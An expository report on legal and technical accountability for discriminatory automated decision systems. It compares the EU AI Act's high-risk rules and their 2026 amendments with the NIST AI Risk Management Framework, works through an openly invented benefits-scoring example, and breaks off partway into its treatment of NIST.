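# Holding Discriminatory Algorithms to Account: the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Civil-Society Audits

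## What accountability means and how automated systems discriminate

Employers, banks and public agencies use software to rank job applicants, set loan terms and pick out benefit claims for inspection. Some of this software treats people worse because of a trait protected by anti-discrimination law, such as sex or ethnic origin. Algorithmic accountability means that those who build or use an automated system must explain it to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

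Three instruments are meant to create accountability where automated systems discriminate. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from a US federal agency. Civil-society groups and newsrooms audit systems from outside, usually uninvited, and publish what they find. Comparing such different instruments requires a definition of accountability that favours none of them. Much of the literature on algorithms uses one borrowed from the study of government.

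### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement for calling someone to account. People can check whether such an arrangement exists without first agreeing on what good conduct is.

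*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the mechanism of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, such as a minister answering to parliament or an agency answering to its auditors.

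The "may" in the last condition means that a consequence must be possible, but the forum need not impose one. Without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is only handing over information. The consequence need not be a fine. Bovens also counts bad publicity, and gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose reputation and career it ruined. The forum can also leave punishment to others, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and relies on parliament to act.

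Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A company that posts a description of its hiring software online has been transparent, but perhaps nobody is obliged to read it, and nobody has the right to a reply. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability because it can give a forum the information it needs.

The definition is less clear about how much compulsion accountability requires. Bovens accepts that an actor can take on the obligation itself, as in voluntary audits, but also writes that the actor must feel obliged to come forward and cannot be free to give any account it likes. A company that adopts a voluntary framework falls somewhere between those two statements. Interest groups are also a borderline case. Bovens discusses them as possible forums but leaves open how far answering to them amounts to full accountability, since they often lack any power to judge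 or sanction.

Later writers applied the scheme to software. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a Dutch welfare-fraud system, quotes the media scholar Maranke Wieringa's 2020 definition of algorithmic accountability as an accountability relationship in which the thing to explain or justify "is an algorithmic system". *Computer Says No* (2021) recounts Wieringa's finding that the duty to explain falls on many actors at different stages of a system's life. If a vendor wrote the software, a ministry supplied the data and a caseworker acted on the score, each can blame the others, which is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

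Sources disagree somewhat about who belongs in the forum, the side to which an account is owed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that people harmed through blameworthy action are almost always entitled to a place in it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a separate party beside developers and regulators, with courts often arbitrating. Either change addresses the worry that a developer and a regulator could settle an account between themselves without the people affected ever seeing it.

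For discrimination by automated systems, the definition comes down to three practical conditions:

- **Documentation.** To explain its conduct, the actor needs a record of what it built, from which data, and how people used it.
- **Measurement.** To judge whether the system discriminates, the forum needs a way to show how it treats different groups.
- **Enforcement.** For consequences to be possible, someone must have the power to impose them.

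The first two conditions have long been connected. *Public Accountability* points out that accounting has always meant both counting things and giving an account of the count, with some consequence in view. But records have no value for accountability by themselves. *Accountability Capture* (2025) interprets Bovens to mean that record-keeping supports accountability where the records help someone give an account to a forum. One condition can also be met without another. A city with immaculate files but no data on its claimants' ethnic origin can describe its procedure in detail but be unable to say whether it discriminates.

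### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and the Racial Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) defines both for racial and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive covers work, education, housing and social security, among other fields.

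An organisation accused of indirect discrimination can defend a neutral rule by showing that it needs the rule. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only a few narrow exceptions, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains.

Once a complainant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation. It must then prove that it did not discriminate, which is difficult if it kept no records. The directive's preamble lets national rules admit statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) identifies two obstacles to establishing the initial facts: the systems are often opaque, and trade or state secrets can prevent complainants from getting information about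 them.

The nearest US terms for direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact, but they match only loosely. A US disparate-treatment claim generally requires intent, whereas *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) stresses that direct discrimination in EU law does not. Disparate impact predates the European concept of indirect discrimination and influenced it. The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a case about a power company that required a school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

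A US disparate-impact employment case has three steps. First, the worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then answers that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

The US government has recently turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*), and the transport, labour and health departments did the same in the summer of 2026. In June 2026 the Justice Department also declared that the disparate-impact guidelines of the employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), were unconstitutional. It argues in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact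 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers into racial discrimination, because they will hire by race to avoid it. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, disagrees, arguing in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the doctrine holds a résumé-scoring machine to the same test as any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (HR Law Watch, 2026) notes that the statute still stands and that private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

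### How a system comes to discriminate

Most of these systems learn from examples. Developers give the software records of past cases, each with some features (age, income, address) and a label (hired or not, fraud or not), and the software works out which features go with which label. It then scores new cases by the same pattern. Solon Barocas, who studies what data analysis means for privacy and fairness, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst went through this process step by step for the US employment regulator. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, traced part of the problem to the choice of what to predict, which is made before any learning begins. "Good employee" could mean long tenure or high sales, and each definition may favour different groups.

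Training data may misrepresent the population. Suppose an employer's records contain few older workers, and the older workers who excel have different credentials from the younger ones who excel. Software trained on these records will mostly learn to favor the credentials of the younger workers, because the records contain more of them.

The software learns from labels, which are the past outcomes recorded in its training data, and treats them as correct however they were produced. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, software trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. In fraud detection, only people whom somebody chose to investigate can be labelled "fraud found". If inspectors spent years visiting one neighbourhood, the files will show a lot of fraud there, partly because that is where they looked.

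A **proxy** is a variable that can stand in for a protected trait because it correlates with that trait. Postal code is the standard example, since in many cities it correlates strongly with ethnic origin. A system can therefore still discriminate by ethnic origin after that variable is deleted from the data. Barocas and Selbst describe how the firm Evolv found that distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of whether an employee would soon quit. Evolv dropped the variable because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept it. An employer could also use a proxy deliberately to hide an intent to discriminate, though accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common, according to both Barocas and Selbst and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025).

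An automated system can be less accurate for some groups than for others because the same features reveal less about them. Hiring software that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will miss capable people who attended less prestigious ones, as members of some protected groups more often did. The software therefore makes more mistakes about those groups. More detailed data might help, but it costs money to collect.

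How a model comes to discriminate matters legally as well as technically. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". An inaccurate model, such as one trained on skewed data, can at least in principle be challenged for failing to predict what the employer claims it does. A model that relies on a proxy is harder to challenge. It may predict job performance quite well precisely because society has distributed opportunity unevenly, which gives the employer a decent argument that the practice is job-related. Barocas and Selbst concluded that US employment law would seem to allow employers to use many such correlations. A gap between groups can therefore be grounds for a legal challenge, but it rarely settles the case.

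### Who does the auditing

In this field, an audit is a systematic examination of an automated system against some standard, and it matters a great deal who carries it out. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff examine the system. They have access to the code, the data and the people who made the decisions, but management decides what anyone else learns. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outside firm. The firm may be franker than an employee, but the client pays it, and the contract usually determines what it may examine and publish.

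Independent outside auditors have no contract with the organisation they audit. They choose their own question and publish what they find. However, they lack inside access, so they may have to submit test cases and examine the results, collect results from users, or obtain documents through freedom-of-information requests. An advocacy audit is an independent audit or investigation that an outside group publishes to force change.

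Even insiders with full access to a system often cannot compare ethnic groups directly, because their organisation holds no data on users' ethnic origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a way round this problem, using the case of the Dutch student-finance agency, whose checks disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. The method searches for clusters of people whom a system treats unusually, without knowing their origin in advance. Someone still has to work out who is in the cluster and whether the treatment is justified.

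### The three instruments

The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. It binds providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. Meding describes it as a mix of product-safety regulation and fundamental-rights protection; part of its structure comes from the EU framework that also governs toys and medical devices. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit and policing. These rules do not yet apply, because the Parliament and Council amended the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponing them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

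The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework sets out activities under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organisations may adopt all, some or none of it, unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes it binding.

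Advocacy audits have no single author or founding date. US civil-rights groups sent matched pairs of Black and white testers to landlords to check for discrimination long before algorithms became a concern, and outside tests of scoring systems apply much the same idea to software. The audited organisation usually has no duty to respond to the auditors, so any pressure on it comes from publicity or from a court or regulator that takes up the findings.

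### An invented benefits office

Suppose a city pays a benefit to people on low incomes and buys software to score the claimants. The score is meant to indicate how likely a claim is to be irregular, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. The city investigates everyone the software flags. Even claimants who have done nothing wrong must then find documents and attend interviews, and their payments may stop during the investigation.

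The claimants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. The software's inputs include postal codes but not ethnic origin. The share of claimants with an irregular claim, which statisticians call the group's base rate, is 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

No real city has these figures. Officials know only about the claims they have investigated, and their past suspicions influenced which claims they chose. In the invented city, the base rates and the status of every claim are stipulated, so the software's flags can be compared with the facts.

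## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The invented city bought its benefits score from a software company. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the company because the Act is rooted in product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to check a product before selling it and keep proof that they did. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, gives the Act's current wording and marks the changes of July 2026.

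A city that writes its own scoring software and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a buyer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. If a benefits office bought a tool to sort its post and started using it to rank claimants, the office would take on all of a provider's duties, probably unintentionally.

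### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I, which lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices. A system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product requires a third-party check before sale. The second is under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

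Most disputes about discrimination concern Annex III. Its employment entry covers software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. Its services entry covers credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and public benefits. The list omits car insurance and the prices that an online shop offers to different customers.

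Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. But a provider cannot simply disclaim a sensitive use in the small print, because Article 3 counts sales material and promotional statements, as well as the instructions, as evidence of the purpose.

The city's score probably falls under the benefits entry, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The inspections are meant to find payments that the city should reduce or reclaim, which weakens any objection from the vendor that its software only picks claims for inspection and that an official decides everything afterwards. The credit-scoring entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud and the benefits entry makes none, which also suggests that the benefits entry covers the score.

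Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into text;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a letter;
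- it looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption is never available to a listed system that profiles people. The Act follows EU data-protection law in defining profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Software that uses facts about a claimant to predict whether the claim is irregular fits this definition. The city's score is therefore high-risk, even though it comes before a caseworker's assessment and its vendor might call it "preparatory" under the last condition.

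This rule makes sense because a ranking can determine which cases an official looks at, even if the official makes every final decision. In the invented city, investigators never meet claimants whom the software does not flag.

A provider can rely on the exemption without anyone's permission, but it must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over its reasoning if a national authority asks.

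### What the vendor must examine

Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them (including under foreseeable misuse), take measures against them, and revisit these steps as data come in from use. An obvious risk is that the benefits score will flag claimants who have done nothing wrong, and flag more of them in one ethnic group than in the other. The vendor might respond by removing postal codes from the inputs, raising the score at which the software flags a claim, or warning the city in the instructions.

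The article requires that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges, which leaves that central decision to the vendor. The vendor must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance, so it cannot choose thresholds to fit the results. But it can still set lenient ones if it can defend them as appropriate to the system's purpose.

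Article 9 covers only the risks that a vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a city suspends payments as soon as the vendor's software flags a claim, a wrong flag will do far more damage than it would if payments continued. The city sets that policy, and the vendor can do little beyond warning against it.

Article 10 covers the data the vendor uses to train, validate and test the system. It applies quite directly to the ways software learns to discriminate. For example, the vendor must state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure". If it trained the benefits score on the city's old case files, an honest vendor would have to write that its labels measure detected irregularities, which depend on where investigators looked.

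Under Article 10, the vendor must then examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This is true of the benefits score, because the next version will learn from whatever investigators find among the claims that this version flags. The vendor must take "appropriate measures" to prevent and mitigate any bias it finds. It must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

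The data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the place where people will use the system. A vendor that trained its software on claims from one city would have to show why the patterns hold in another city with different benefits and a different population.

The vendor needs data on people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups. Article 4a, which the Parliament and Council added in 2026, allows the vendor to process such sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

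### The technical documentation

Before selling the system, the vendor must put together the technical documentation described in Article 11 and Annex IV, and afterwards keep it up to date. The documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. For someone investigating discrimination, these would be the most useful of its contents:

- what the vendor designed the system to optimise for, and why it made its main design choices, including its assumptions about the groups concerned;
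- where the training data came from, and how people selected and labelled them;
- the metrics with which the vendor measured "potentially discriminatory impacts";
- how accurate the system is for specific groups, and what sources of discrimination the vendor foresees;
- the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

The list follows the causes of discrimination fairly closely, from the choice of what to predict to the labelling of past cases. The signatures help a little with the problem of many hands, because a signed report at least links a test result to a person. The vendor must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

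It is less clear how detailed the Annex IV documentation has to be. Its contents are required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and a hurried reader might think one sentence on each item was complete. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text contains no sample analysis, minimum sample size or required list of groups.

### Logs, instructions, oversight and accuracy

Articles 12 to 15 concern the design of the system. It must record events automatically so that people can later trace how it behaved. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance), Article 12 prescribes what the logs must contain. For a benefits score, it gives only the purposes the logs must serve, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, and the vendor decides which events are relevant. The vendor and the city must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A claimant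 who challenges a decision a year later may find that the record of their score no longer exists, unless another law required the city to keep it.

Article 13 requires instructions that the city can understand. They must give the system's level of accuracy and describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights. They must also report how the system performs for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The vendor will presumably decide that as well. If the instructions gave a single accuracy figure for all claimants, the city would not learn how accurate the system is for group A or group B.

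Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the city, a caseworker must be able to look at a flagged claim and drop it. This may help individual claimants, but it is a poor way to discover discrimination. A caseworker who sees one file at a time can't easily tell that the software flags innocent people in group A more often than in group B, because that requires a count across many cases.

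Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must declare in the instructions. If the system continues to learn in use, the vendor must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

### Quality management

Article 17 adds duties that apply to the company as a whole rather than to a single system. The company must have written policies and procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping, incident reports and dealings with the authorities. It must also have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

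This is narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense. Under such a framework, employees answer to their managers, and the company need not tell anyone outside. The framework could still help an outside forum later, since an authority could use it to begin finding out who approved a biased data set.

### What the city must do

A deployer has fewer duties, most of them in Article 26. The city must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system on them. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority and stop using the system.

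A city that never compares the two ethnic groups is unlikely to notice a difference between them, so it may never have such a reason. Article 4a now also allows deployers to use sensitive data to detect bias, but it expressly does not require them to.

Article 27 also requires the city to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The city must describe how it will use the score, for how long and how often, which groups this is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain. A serious assessment of the benefits score would discuss wrongly suspended payments and the burden that an investigation places on innocent claimants. It would also explain who can restore a payment, and how fast.

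The city sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. It does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 does not require it to consult any claimants. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the vendor, which saves work but may bring in assumptions made for a different setting.

Most private companies do not have to carry out this assessment. Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that filters job applicants with high-risk software must inform its workers and the applicants, but does not have to document whom the software may harm.

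### The vendor checks itself

Under Article 43, the provider of the benefits score, like the provider of any other Annex III system outside biometrics, must check that the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plans for later monitoring match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

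The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which a notified body must assess if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or if none exist. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a member state has designated to do these checks. They can examine the training data, demand more tests, run tests themselves and refuse a certificate. The city's vendor faces no comparable assessment before sale, whether or not it follows any standard.

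The vendor must next register the system in an EU database under Article 49, with a short description of the system's data, inputs and "operating logic". Public authorities must also register their use of a system, and they may not use one that the vendor hasn't registered. Private employers and banks don't have to register their use. The public can therefore learn from the database that a hiring product exists, but not which companies use it.

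After the sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Much of this data would have to come from the city. Article 73 also requires the vendor to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count as one, as can a death or a power failure. Discrimination is harder to notice than a power failure, however, and the vendor may reasonably doubt whether a statistical difference between groups breaks the law.

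### Who can read the records

All these duties produce a good deal of paper. For the benefits score, the records and their readers are as follows.

| Record | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management, bias tests and the monitoring plan | Vendor | National authorities |
| Quality-management documents | Vendor | National authorities |
| Logs | The software records them; vendor and city keep those they control | National authorities, on request |
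| Instructions for use | Vendor | The city, and the public through the EU database |
| Declaration of conformity | Vendor | National authorities, and the public through the EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | City | The market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary |
| Database entries | Vendor and city | The public |

The authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. Bodies that enforce equality law can get this information through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. A claimant is entitled to know that the city uses the system and, under Article 86, can ask for an explanation of its role in certain adverse decisions. Neither right covers the technical documentation, so the claimant, like a journalist, would normally be unable to see the tests that compare groups A and B.

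Even the database entries for policing, migration and border control systems are in a section that the public cannot see. Outside scrutiny of discrimination is already difficult in these areas.

### No limit on disparity

The Act sets exact periods for keeping documentation (ten years), keeping logs (six months) and reporting incidents (15 days), but it sets no numerical limit on differences between groups. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the software flags more innocent claimants in group A than in group B. The vendor must have examined this difference, recorded it and taken appropriate measures. No article states how large the remaining difference may be or which measure of difference the vendor should use.

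There is a case for leaving a numerical limit out of the Act. Article 10 refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", which doesn't set a fixed limit either. Whether a rule is indirectly discriminatory depends on whether the organisation can justify it, so the same statistical gap might be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. A single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and vendors might treat it as permission to discriminate up to that limit.

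But because the wording is open, a vendor can meet every listed requirement and still sell a system that discriminates. The CE mark shows that the vendor considers its system compliant. A claimant can still sue under anti-discrimination law, and the court will examine any disadvantage the system causes and whether it is justified, without accepting the mark as a defence.

### Where the standards and guidelines stand

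Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's open wording more concrete. The Commission requests them, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop them. Following a standard is voluntary, but once it is cited in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and the organisations had published it by the end of July. The Official Journal now cites it, and according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

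EN 18286 sets requirements for an organisation's quality-management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). This corresponds to Article 17, so the standard mostly concerns procedures. A company could comply fully, with an orderly process for testing bias and a named manager in charge, and still decide that a large gap between groups A and B is acceptable.

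The standard most relevant to discrimination is the one on bias, which CEN and CENELEC have been drafting as prEN 18283. They had not published it by the end of July 2026, when they called EN 18286 the first standard in support of the Act. The progress of prEN 18283 since then is unclear. Its drafters could cover only methods for measuring bias, or they could also specify how much bias a provider may leave in place. Much of what Article 10 will mean in practice depends on that choice.

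Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" as a fallback, for example if the standards arrive late or do too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if the Official Journal cites no standard on the requirements in question and will probably not cite one within a reasonable time. A weak bias standard cited in the Official Journal could therefore prevent the Commission from adopting its own specifications on bias.

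Article 6(5) also required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In July, the European Parliament and Council still cited delayed guidance as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but did not specify which guidance. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version of the guidelines. They matter less for the benefits score than for most systems, because the profiling rule already determines its classification. Providers of software that only sorts or summarises files need the examples more.

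### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the Parliament and Council explain that standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and the burden of compliance had turned out "heavier than expected".

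Smaller firms get lighter paperwork. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already submit simplified technical documentation, and the regulation extends this to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown that category. Both groups must still cover the elements of Annex IV. Small and medium-sized enterprises can now also use simplified quality management, previously limited to the very smallest firms, provided that they have no partner or linked companies. But a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its software can do, since a start-up with 20 employees could sell benefits-scoring software to half the cities in a country.

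The regulation also shortens the database entry for a provider that considers its own system exempt under Article 6(3). The provider must still name the condition it relies on, such as "preparatory task", but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the system. The preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial" for public accountability, but the entry now shows the public only which condition the provider chose. National authorities can request the document that contains the provider's reasoning, but members of the public have no such right.

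Two smaller changes affect monitoring and the city's assessment. The Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the vendor's monitoring plan, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. In its assessment, the city may now copy or cross-reference relevant parts of the data-protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. This avoids duplicate work, but privacy officers do not always ask who will lose money because of a wrong score.

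The Parliament and Council did not change Annex III's list of uses, the profiling rule or self-assessment for benefits, hiring and credit. They also kept the core duties on risk management and human oversight.

Article 111 covers systems already in use. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply, the duties apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city started using its score in 2026 and nobody changes the design, the vendor and the city have until that date.

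A private employer with old hiring software faces no final deadline. According to the preamble, the grace period applies to a system's type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold a single copy in time can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. This gives vendors of hiring software a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. Few will want to stop updating their software for long, so how long they remain exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

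### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics have objected from the start that the Act lets companies and standards bodies settle questions about people's rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this argument about the Commission's first draft in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Because the draft's requirements were so general, they expected standards bodies to make the real rules. Those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private and have little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament cannot veto their standards. Most providers would also assess their own systems, so few outsiders would examine a system before it reached the market.

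In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and more than a hundred other organisations objected to the exemption from high-risk status. They argued that developers would decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk and would have an obvious incentive to decide that they were not. The profiling rule in the adopted Act answers much of this objection where software scores individuals, as in the invented city. It does not help if a vendor wrongly concludes that its product does not profile anyone, and the shorter database entry makes that mistake harder for outsiders to spot.

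*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by the law and ethics researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, considers three options for a standard on fairness. Standards bodies could answer the moral questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could write down an existing consensus, but where there is none, the decision would be left to developers. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer a third option, in which standards require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with a legitimate say in the matter can decide locally. In the invented city, the vendor would publish how often its software wrongly flags people in each group, and the elected council would decide whether to accept it.

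Defenders of the Act's approach can point out that no legislature could write sensible thresholds for uses as different as exam scoring, border control and benefits. Experts can revise a standard more quickly than the Parliament and Council can amend a law. The provider also knows its system better than any outside assessor, and outside assessment has a weakness too, since the provider pays for it. Some critics thought that even the original draft demanded too much. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, accused it of overregulation in *Ex Machina* (2022), and the legislators' complaint in 2026 about the burden of compliance suggests that they had come to share some of that concern.

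These arguments for flexibility are fairly convincing reasons for not setting a numerical threshold, but much less convincing reasons for secrecy. A vendor can be free to choose a suitable threshold and still publish it, along with the system's results against it. Currently, the vendor sets the threshold, tests the system, certifies the result and keeps the evidence on file, where only an authority can ask to see it.

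Standardisation is more open than its critics sometimes suggest. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Act also tells participants to seek a balanced representation of interests. But the process remains hard to follow from outside. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

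The Commission could also require outside checks without a new law, because Article 43(6) empowers it to extend assessment by notified bodies to benefits, hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Direct evidence of how well internal control prevents harm will be scarce for some time, since no provider has to carry it out under the Act before December 2027.

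## What the NIST framework asks of organisations

If the invented city and its vendor were in the United States, neither would have to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, but both could use it to decide what to check before the software flagged any claims. Congress directed NIST in 2020 to produce the framework, and the agency held three workshops and took comments on two drafts before publishing it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size in any sector, and it covers safety, security, privacy and energy use as well as discrimination.

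NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An organisation therefore estimates the risk of discrimination, compares it with other risks and decides what to do about it. In court, however, an employer that has broken the law cannot defend itself by showing that it had judged the risk acceptable. NIST does expect organisations to obey the law, and the first item in its framework is that they understand and document their legal duties.

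The AI Act gives the vendor and the city separate lists of duties. NIST treats both as "AI actors" who share responsibility for the system, so they would have to agree on who tests what. Advocacy groups and affected communities are a separate audience. Their role is to inform the people who build and run the system by explaining the context, proposing norms and pointing out harm, but the framework gives them no power to demand an answer.

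### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Five of them mean roughly the following:

- valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system does what its intended use requires, and it keeps doing so under the expected conditions;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users and can withstand or recover from unexpected events;
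- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it works and what its output means in context;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.

The remaining two, "accountable and transparent" and "fair with harmful bias managed", matter most for discrimination. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know it. These people presumably include benefit claimants.

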